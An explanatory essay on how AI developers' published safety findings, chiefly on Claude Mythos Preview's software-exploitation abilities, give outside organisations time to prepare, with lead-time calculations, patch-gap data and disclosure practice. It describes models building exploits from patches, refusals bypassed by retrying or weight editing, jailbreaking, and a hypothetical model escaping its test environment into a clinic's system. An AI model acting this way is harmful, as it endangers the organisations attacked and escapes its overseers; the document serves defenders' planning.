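# Advance publication of AI developers' safety findings and how well outside organisations can prepare

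## Safety findings, and the organisations that depend on hearing of them

Companies that build large AI models test them before offering them to customers. Some tests look for the ability to do serious harm, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. A *safety finding* is a developer's result about what its model can do, tends to do or has done that bears on such harm. The developer learns it first, but much of the work of limiting the harm falls to others. A hospital has to update its machines, a bank has to watch for intruders, and a volunteer has to repair code that thousands of companies run. Most such organisations get neither early access to the model nor a private briefing. These *non-participating organisations*, or *outsiders*, depend on what the developer publishes and when.

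Outside organisations' preparations matter even where developers are careful. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a developer can decline to build a capability or restrict who gets it, but the price of reaching a given capability keeps falling, so the rest of society has to adapt too. Training the language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper uses phishing emails to illustrate three kinds of adaptation: avoidance (a company makes its staff's contact details hard to find), defence (it trains staff to spot forged messages) and remedy (it limits the damage once a thief is in, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand). All of these take money and time, and it is hard to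 plan them for a threat that nobody has described.

### How a developer arrives at a finding

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general sale because of its skill at attacking software, describes the company's testing sequence. Testing begins during training, when staff save copies of the unfinished model, known as snapshots, and run automated tests on several of them. They also test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Alongside these tests, they conduct red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much further people get with the model than without it. These methods take longer, so Anthropic ran the biological ones on an earlier snapshot, and part of the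 evidence therefore existed before the final model did.

The next stage is use inside the company, where a model can also do damage because it works on the company's own systems. Before giving staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, which it had never done before. Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April.

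The finding about attacks on software came out of tests in that period. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which a model gets known flaws in Firefox and has to turn them into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The team then tested the model on real software without giving it known flaws. They placed a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to read, run and experiment with the code. A month earlier, Anthropic had written publicly that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of the model customers could buy, but Anthropic's staff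 were already using a much stronger one.

Findings reach the public in several sorts of document:

- A *system card* covers one model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually on release day. Two closely related models may share a card, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an undated product page.
- A *risk report* appears periodically and assesses the risk from all of a developer's models, sometimes including unreleased ones. Developers may update it between editions: Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out on the same day as the Mythos Preview card.
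- A *threat report* recounts how people have misused models already on offer.
- An *incident notice* concerns a single event, such as a model getting into a system it had no permission to enter.

Reading only one of these can mislead. Anthropic judged in the card that catastrophic risks "remain low" under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, and added that the policy had not required it to withhold the model. A hospital's IT manager who stopped at that conclusion would have missed the finding that mattered most to the hospital. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found it alarming that the policy's structure had not picked up the danger.

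### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could use. The glossary entry for *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls as well as in its systems, but here the word mostly means a flaw in software. An *exploit* is the method or code that takes advantage of the flaw. A *patch* is the change to the software that removes the flaw. The maintainer, which is the company or group of volunteers responsible for the program, writes the patch, and then every user has to install it.

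A *zero-day* is a flaw for which no patch exists because the maintainer does not yet know of it or has not yet fixed it. The name refers to the number of days the maintainer has had to work on a fix. NIST defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability, and users have little direct defence against it. The danger continues after a patch is published. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers compare the old and new versions of the program and work back from the changes to the flaw, which lets them attack everyone who has yet to install the update. Security specialists call a flaw at this stage an *N-day*, and they call the period in which some machines remain exposed the *patch gap*.

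For this reason people who find flaws usually practise *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*: they tell the maintainer privately and publish after the flaw is patched or a deadline passes. AI models complicate this practice mainly because they find so many flaws. They also make it harder to give the skill to defenders alone, because finding flaws is a *dual-use capability*, useful for both attack and defence. Carlini and colleagues report that they never trained Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at writing patches.

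### A capability, a flaw, an incident

Safety findings differ in what they are about, and what an outsider can do on hearing one depends on this.

Some safety findings concern a capability. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. A hospital can infer from this that many patches are likely to arrive soon and that attackers may before long have similar tools, though it has nothing to install yet because the statement doesn't specify a flaw. The hospital can list its machines, find the ones nobody has updated for years, and arrange staff cover for a busy period. Computer Weekly reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice, telling all organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across every type of software they use.

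Other findings concern a flaw in one particular program. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When an OpenBSD machine sends data over the internet, the receiving machine reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code failed to check one number in those reports. An attacker could set that number to an absurd value, making the system delete the only entry in the list and then crash when it tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched the flaw. A company that hears of it can follow a routine procedure of finding which of its machines run OpenBSD and updating them, and its staff need no knowledge of AI. Before the patch existed, though, only the maintainers could repair the code, and publishing the details would mostly have helped attackers. When Carlini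 and colleagues wrote, more than 99% of the flaws they had found had not yet been patched, so they withheld the details.

A finding can also be an incident in which a model has acted on an outsider's systems. Suppose a model leaves its developer's test environment, finds a password and logs in to a clinic's booking system. The developer needs to tell the clinic directly, with the dates and the route the model took, so that the clinic can change passwords and restore any altered records. Other clinics need *indicators of compromise*, which are technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that help defenders recognise an attack in their own logs. A general statement that the model is good at hacking would not help any of them find out whether it had been in their systems. NCSC New Zealand, the country's cyber security agency, includes "assuming compromise" in its advice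 on frontier AI, on the grounds that some AI-assisted attacks will be difficult to prevent or detect, but organisations that follow this advice still need to know what to look for.

News of a flaw loses most of its value to a defender who has installed the patch, while news of a capability stays relevant as long as there are unknown flaws to find and becomes more urgent as other developers catch up.

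### Who learns what

The developer's staff learn of safety findings first, and some of Anthropic's were using Mythos Preview for weeks before the public announcement. Outside evaluators come next. Anthropic gave the model to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and used their results in its assessment. Some evaluators also publish their findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tracked these abilities since 2023, ran its own tests and called the model a step up over earlier ones in a summary carried by OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Published results like these matter to outside organisations because they cannot run such tests themselves.

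In a *restricted release*, a developer gives a model only to partner organisations it has chosen. In a *general release*, it offers the model to any customer, with or without safeguards on dangerous uses. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. A partner can run the model on its own code to see what an attacker would find. Maintainers outside the programme learn less, because they typically receive only a report on a flaw in their own software.

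Everyone else gets the public documents and, later, the patches. A hospital that runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's repairs even if nobody there has read a system card. But it has to install them, and it does not know in advance which ones will come or how many. Microsoft's repairs also do not cover software that the hospital commissioned for itself, or a scanner whose manufacturer is not a partner.

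### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

The first prominent case of a developer withholding a language model came in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that produced unusually coherent text. OpenAI declined to release the full model because it feared misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. Instead, it published a paper and a much smaller model, which MIT Technology Review put at about 8% of the full size. In May, OpenAI named its policy *staged release*, under which it would release larger versions one by one to give people time to assess each and discuss the consequences.

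Meanwhile a few partners had the full model. By August four research organisations were studying it, OpenAI reported, and Cornell researchers had found that 72% of readers in one group judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI published the full model nine months after the first announcement. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

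The Mythos Preview card of April 2026 was the first full system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not making generally available. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter described this as a return to OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 in 2019, with "elements of a publicity stunt", but allowed that the caution might be justified. Mowshowitz thinks the cases differ, because OpenAI was taking a general precaution against effects it could not predict, while Anthropic was responding to a specific danger it had demonstrated. I think he has the stronger argument, if only because anyone can inspect the patches for OpenBSD and other software. Still, with more than 99% of the flaws undisclosed, outsiders had to take most of the evidence on trust. The two warnings differed more in what people could do about them. In 2019 OpenAI could suggest little to the public beyond more scepticism about what they read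 online, whereas an organisation that believed the 2026 warning could act on it by updating its machines.

Withholding a model gives outsiders *lead time*, the time between a published warning and when attackers can first use the capability. Withholding helps only if the lead time is at least as long as outsiders' *preparation time*, the time they need to read the warning, decide what to do, and pay for and install defences. Other developers can shorten the lead time by replicating the model. By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet released a model of its full size. By November, others had released larger ones. The *open-weight lag* is the time until a freely downloadable model matches a capability first seen in a closed one. For GPT-2, judging by size alone, it was between six and nine months.

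## How much time a published warning gives

Lead time runs out when attackers get hold of the dangerous ability, which can happen in four ways: the developer puts the model on general sale, a rival company sells one that is just as capable, someone releases an equally capable *open-weight* model (one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run), or a thief copies the original. The earliest of these events is the one that counts. Write P for the date on which the developer publishes the warning, and G, R, O and T for the dates of the general release, the rival's model, the open-weight model and the theft. Then:

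lead time = min(G, R, O, T) − P

An organisation needs this to be no shorter than its preparation time.

Suppose a developer publishes a warning on 1 March and plans to sell the model from 1 July, 122 days later. If a rival starts selling an equally capable model on 1 May, the lead time is only 61 days, and an organisation that needs 80 will not be ready. Delaying the developer's own release until September would not help, because the rival's model would already be on sale. Publishing the warning on 1 February would have given the organisation 89 days, which is enough. A developer adds a day of lead time for each day it brings a warning forward, unless the warning prompts a rival to release sooner. Postponing its release adds lead time only if that release would have come before the other three events that can end the lead time.

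### How long safeguards hold

The warning period ends when attackers can use the dangerous ability, which may be later than the general release. Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale in June 2026, is the same model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that went only to selected partners. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, explains that the difference is that classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject, check everything a user sends to Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Fable 5 either refuses it or passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user is notified.

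If safeguards like these stop attackers for another *s* days, the general release counts from G + *s* instead of G. The same goes for a rival's model. But nobody can know *s* beforehand. Anthropic warned that its precautions were imperfect. Bernardi and colleagues point out that users can get round many safeguards by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. Some developers also leave safeguards out because they can make a product worse. The value of *s* probably differs between attackers. A patient criminal group with many accounts may get through in days, while a beginner may never manage it. Stricter classifiers would lengthen *s*, but they would also block defenders, because a security team looking for flaws in its own code sends much the same requests as an intruder.

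Anthropic does not seem to count on a large *s* for its newest models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers".

For open-weight models, *s* is close to zero. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer can monitor requests and ban users only while it controls access to the model. The developer can also train the model to refuse, but people who have the weights can often easily undo that training. In AISI's tests, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

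### How soon other models catch up

Amodei says American AI companies are usually a few months or less apart and usually lead Chinese models by six to twelve months at most, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The research organisation Epoch AI measured the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, using an index that combines many tests of general ability.

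The lag seems to be longer for attacking software. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program. It also had them attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged that GLM-5.2 was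 probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

These lags measure how old a closed model is when an open-weight model matches it. An outsider who has just read a warning needs to know how long the newest closed model will stay ahead, which can be quite different when progress comes in jumps. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI released in April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has observed. It cautions that its figures do not predict whether future open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

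Part of the answer came in August, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, among the models Z.ai had compared, only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for real flaws. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic then ran itself. On ExploitBench's flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, none of which Opus 4.6 could do. After Anthropic's researchers altered the weights to weaken its refusals, GLM-5.3 could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in warning about open ones,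 but Z.ai's own scores also suggest that GLM-5.3 is good at building exploits.

By this measure, an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview in four to five months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag on a broader index of cyber tests, where GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, those closed models date from the start of 2026, before Mythos Preview was announced. When an open-weight model catches up therefore depends on which ability an organisation is worried about. A company that mainly fears attacks through its employees' browsers should plan on four to five months.

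The date of a theft is the hardest of the four to estimate. Bernardi and colleagues mention Llama, a model whose weights Meta gave to researchers on request in 2023. The weights appeared openly on the internet one week later. Partners who use Claude models don't receive the weights, so a thief would have to break into Anthropic's systems or those of a company that runs the model for it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to make such theft harder, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A thief has good reason to keep the theft secret, so outsiders could go on preparing for weeks after their lead time had run out.

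### How long preparation takes

Preparation time varies a great deal between organisations. The most convenient figure is the average time they take to repair a known flaw, which the security company Edgescan put at about 63 days in its 2025 report. Part of the delay is unavoidable. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that IT staff often have to test a patch in case it crashes something, and that many patches require them to take a system out of service for a while. A hospital can only take a system out of service when nobody needs it.

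Sixty-three days is only a rough proxy for preparation time, because preparing for a new capability differs from repairing one flaw. Switching on automatic updates for office computers might take an afternoon, while replacing machines that no longer receive updates could take a year and require a new budget. Attackers have fewer constraints. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open releases who says a ransomware gang, which locks an organisation's files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

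Organisations also face the 63-day patch gap again with every new patch. Working back from a patch to the flaw it fixes used to take rare expertise. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The model built eight working exploits from each set, even though Microsoft does not publish Windows source code. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits once the team switched off their safeguards. Axios reports that the first demonstration of a Windows flaw took 31 minutes and the longest exploit about 5.7 hours. The Decoder quotes the team's estimate that one person could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars.

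The costs can be much lower. In another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and built a working exploit by combining that flaw with another known one. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

Real attackers are also fast. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. An organisation that takes an average of 63 days to repair a flaw can therefore be exposed for almost all of that time. Neither case shows that the attackers had help from AI.

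An attack may even come before users can install the patch. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a patch is visible in the shared code before it reaches users' computers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such patches into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The Russian technology site iXBT gives further details in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The researchers told the model which version of the browser to attack and gave it the public code changes made since. It picked out the security patches, chose flaws that it could chain together, and within 12 to 48 hours had an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a particular web page. Each attack also used a previously unpublished flaw to escape the isolated process in which Firefox displays pages. Mozilla fixed that flaw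 on 27 October after Epoch AI's researchers reported it. The same method failed on Chrome despite about $100,000 of attempts.

A company that installed every Firefox update on the day it appeared would still have been vulnerable during those weeks. Faster patching helps a lot, but organisations also need to limit what an intruder can reach from a single computer, and maintainers need to deliver repairs sooner after writing them. All of this is easier to do before attackers have the capability than during a run of urgent patches.

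### The warnings so far

Developers have warned the public several times before a more capable model became available. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach a high level of ability in biology, and in December 2025 it said the same about cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having reached that level in cybersecurity, came out on 5 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's records. Z.ai gave a shorter warning in August 2026. It published GLM-5.3's scores on cyber ability tests but, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model.

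The table counts the days from each warning to the first release that could have ended the lead time, ignoring any safeguards.

| Warning | Published | Release | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on biology | June 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | about 30 |
| OpenAI on cybersecurity | December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | about 60 |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (a rival's model), 23 April 2026 | 16 |
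| | | Fable 5 (Anthropic's own), 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| OpenAI on Astra | 7 August 2026 | Astra, 3 September 2026 | 27 |
| Z.ai on GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3's weights, about two weeks later | about 14 |
| Anthropic on its next model | 30 November 2026 | no date announced | unknown |

None of the warnings gave outsiders much more than two months' notice, and those about a finished or nearly finished model mostly gave less than one. The two forecasts applied to whatever OpenAI built next, so OpenAI could publish them before it had a particular model to describe.

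OpenAI gave outside organisations 27 days' warning of Astra's rollout by publishing its concern before it was certain. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model would reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's own risk framework. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level and began the rollout two days later. Had it waited for confirmation, outsiders would have had two days' notice. Even so, an organisation that needed 63 days to prepare and began on 7 August would have finished on 9 October, five weeks after the rollout started. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the version on general sale refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, so how much those five weeks mattered depends on *s*.

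Anthropic's announcement of 30 November, unlike the others, was about a delay and contained no new finding about what a model could do. Press reports disagree about what the company delayed. Johnson writes that it delayed the public release of its latest model by six weeks. The Associated Press says that Anthropic put back the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a report from CNN, says that the company delayed pretraining by six weeks and separately paused general releases of new advanced models, with no stated end. The CNN report fits the passage that Johnson quotes, in which Amodei ties the pause to the misuse classifiers and gives no number of weeks.

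The delay to pretraining postpones the general release of a model that does not yet exist, giving outsiders up to six more weeks to prepare, provided that no rival releases a comparable model first. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are so close together, but that closeness also means a rival could easily eliminate the extra time. Better protection of the weights could matter more to outsiders, since it makes an early theft less likely. The pause in general releases affects models that Anthropic already has, but outsiders cannot plan around it without an end date.

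Outside organisations can't check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. It also notes that the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. Its author still believes that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Even if every date were right, a hospital would know only that a model was coming later than planned, not when it would arrive or what it would be able to do.

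### The Mythos warning, day by day

The dates in the Mythos Preview case are firm enough to use in the formula. Anthropic gave its staff the model on 24 February 2026 and published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April. Fable 5, the guarded version of its successor, went on general sale on 9 June, 63 days after the card. If Anthropic had been the only company able to build such a model, and nobody had stolen it, the lead time would have been 63 days. An organisation that started work on the day of the announcement and took exactly Edgescan's average time would have finished on the day Fable 5 came out.

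OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's warning. In AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones", an early version of Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did about as well. This makes GPT-5.5 the first rival model that might count as equal to Mythos Preview, although ten attempts are too few for a close comparison. The test also covers only part of what Anthropic had warned about. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that the intruder already has access when the attack begins. A model could do well on the test without being as good as Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws in a web browser.

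GLM-5.3's weights became available around the end of August, roughly 140 days after the card. That is the latest the lead time for building browser exploits could plausibly have ended, because an attacker could then remove the safeguards from their own copy of the model. The last column of the table below shows what outsiders would have gained if Anthropic had published on the first day its staff had the model.

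| Event | Days from the system card (7 April) | Days from internal use (24 February) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | 16 | 58 |
| Fable 5, 9 June | 63 | 105 |
| GLM-5.3's weights, late August | about 140 | about 180 |

GPT-5.5 arrived 47 days too soon for an organisation that needs 63 days to prepare. The warning could still help that organisation, which may have had some protection during those 47 days, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards and an attacker could not simply ask it to break into a company. If the safeguards held until 9 June, the organisation had enough time. If they failed in the first week, it had only about three of the nine weeks it needed. The actual lead time was therefore between 16 and roughly 140 days, assuming that nobody stole either model, and public evidence does not show where in that range it fell. Starting late was still worthwhile, because an organisation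 that began in May could finish well before GLM-5.3 appeared and would have been better prepared for attackers using that model than one that had decided in April that it was already too late.

Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had kept Mythos off general sale from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By the formula, outsiders benefited little from the wait after 23 April unless GPT-5.5's safeguards were working, because Anthropic's own release was no longer the earliest date. An earlier warning would have been more certain to help them.

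An earlier warning would also have had less evidence behind it. To give an organisation 63 days before GPT-5.5, Anthropic would have had to publish by 19 February, five days before its staff began using Mythos Preview. By then it had what it calls "early indications" from training that the model would be very capable, and it was worried enough to arrange the 24-hour review before internal use. But it had not yet run the tests that showed what the model could do to real software. A warning in mid-February would have been a forecast, like OpenAI's of December 2025, and a hospital deciding whether to spend money in response would have had no patched flaws or count of successful attacks to look at.

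## What a report must say before outsiders can act on it

An early warning is of little use to an organisation that can't work out from it what to do. Published safety findings mostly contain some mix of a general warning, a measured capability with the test conditions, a list of affected products and patches, and indicators of compromise. Each of these allows a different response but also helps attackers in some way.

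### What each level of detail allows

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser (Anthropic, 2026). A hospital that believes this general warning can bring forward next year's security budget and install overdue updates, but it cannot tell which machines to start with. Attackers learn only that a language model can find such flaws, which may prompt some to try the models they can already buy.

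Measurements of what a model can do help an organisation decide which of its defences still work. Carlini and colleagues scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times with Mythos Preview. The model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Linux's layers of protection stopped it from turning any of them into a working attack. When it started from an ordinary user's account, however, it could combine two, three or sometimes four flaws to take full control of the machine. An IT team can infer that a stolen staff password has become more dangerous, and limit who can log in to important servers. Carlini and colleagues also expect that defences that block an attack outright should keep their value, but that those that only make an attack tedious will become less effective, because a model gets through tedious steps quickly.

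Attackers can use the same information to choose targets and estimate costs. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total, and one sophisticated Linux exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The team also described its method, which anyone with a capable model can copy. The model rates each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw, then starts with the highest-rated files.

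Administrators can see from a list of affected products exactly what to fix. Anthropic reported a flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's program for running many isolated virtual machines on one computer. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the affected versions as 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0, and the repaired ones as 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, added that customers who could not upgrade could switch off an optional feature instead, with some loss of speed. Attackers can also learn from such a list which component to examine, so publication helps mainly those who install the patch before someone builds an exploit.

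Carlini and colleagues may have described the same flaw on the day the database entry appeared. They wrote about a virtual machine program, which they declined to name, that let a malicious guest machine write into the host's memory. If the program was Firecracker, outsiders could read both accounts that day, but only the database entry gave the name and version number they needed to make repairs.

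Searching logs for indicators of compromise reveals past break-ins better than it stops future ones, because attackers who see a published list learn which traces defenders have noticed and can move to new addresses. A report about a capability that nobody has yet used in an attack cannot include indicators.

### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

The cybersecurity section of the Mythos Preview system card takes up seven of its 244 pages. The technical post by Carlini and colleagues, published the same day, has far more on the subject. The first three tests in the table are in the card, and the other two are only in the post.

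| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35 challenges from hacking competitions | solved all of them in all 10 attempts | no figure in the text |
| CyberGym | reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a short description | 83% | 67% |
| Firefox 147 | turn known flaws into working exploits | 181 exploits, plus 29 cases of partial control | 2 exploits |
| OSS-Fuzz | crash about 1,000 open-source projects, from about 7,000 starting points | full control of 10 fully patched targets | no full control |
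| Linux kernel | exploit 40 known flaws that the model had picked from a list of 100 | succeeded on more than half | not reported |

Cybench adds little, and Anthropic itself considers it too easy to be informative about current models. The Firefox result is the most striking but needs the most careful reading. The test ran the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that isolates it on a user's computer, and almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. The 181 successes therefore show how reliably the model can exploit a promising flaw, not how many separate ways into a browser it knew. The model still did better than earlier models after Anthropic removed those two flaws. The OSS-Fuzz result is closer to what worries defenders, because the ten programs the model took over were fully up to date.

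A short passage near the end of the cybersecurity section may be the most useful one for a hospital. Outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name there, built simulated networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which are common weaknesses in real organisations. Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and turbines, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks by itself if their security was weak. A security team could use the testers' three weaknesses as a list of what to fix first.

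Anthropic withheld the details of almost every flaw. Carlini and colleagues only outlined the browser exploits, the weaknesses in cryptography libraries and the ways into closed-source operating systems. But they named a few flaws that maintainers had fixed. One, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, let anyone on the internet take full control of a server running the file-sharing service NFS. A hospital that keeps files on such a server could look up the FreeBSD advisory and update the server that day. The team also mentioned that version 8.1 of the video software FFmpeg fixed three of the flaws the model had found.

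The post's general advice applied more widely than its list of products. Carlini and colleagues told defenders to turn on automatic updates where possible, to treat updates that fix known flaws as urgent, and to use publicly available models to search their own code. They also advised planning for a critical flaw in old software that nobody supports. This last point is probably the most relevant to a hospital with an ageing scanner or a utility with a control system it can rarely switch off. Neither could learn from the documents whether its equipment contained one of the undisclosed flaws, so they could only assume that it might and separate the equipment from the office network.

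### Proving possession of a secret

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding so much made some of their claims difficult to verify. To compensate, they published *hash commitments*, which let a finder prove later that it held a document on a certain date without revealing the document at the time. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters. The finder can publish this string without revealing the contents, because it is not feasible to work back from the string to the document. The finder also cannot substitute another document later, because it is not feasible to write two different documents with the same string.

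Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a booking program on 1 April. She writes a report, posts its hash publicly and sends the report itself only to the program's maintainer. In June, after the maintainer has released a patch, she publishes the report. Anyone can then compute the report's hash and compare it with the one she posted in April. The two will not match if she has changed even a comma.

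Anthropic's republished version of the post's appendix lists 15 such strings, including ones for two browser exploits, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and three flaws in cryptography libraries. Anthropic promised to replace each string with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainer. For flaws reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest.

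Until then the strings proved very little. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files behind them could be empty. A hospital also could not use a 56-character string to protect anything. Commitments make it easier to hold a finder to account afterwards, but they do not add useful detail to a warning.

Anthropic has since turned the practice into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes what the ledger shows at each stage. It shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, then adds the severity, and adds the project and the type of flaw once the disclosure window closes. Readers can then download the underlying document and check its hash. Anthropic keeps every hash on the list even if it withdraws the finding. Otherwise, a finder could commit to hundreds of guesses,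 delete the failures and reveal only the correct ones.

Anthropic takes the ledger's "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. A hash proves that Anthropic had a document only from the day outsiders could see the hash, so a sceptic should ignore that column and rely on saved copies of the ledger. The ledger also does not show what became of the 15 strings from April, because it uses a longer type of hash and a different document format. By November the ledger identified a flaw that gave an ordinary FreeBSD user full control of the machine, which fits the description of one April commitment, but only the original document could confirm the match.

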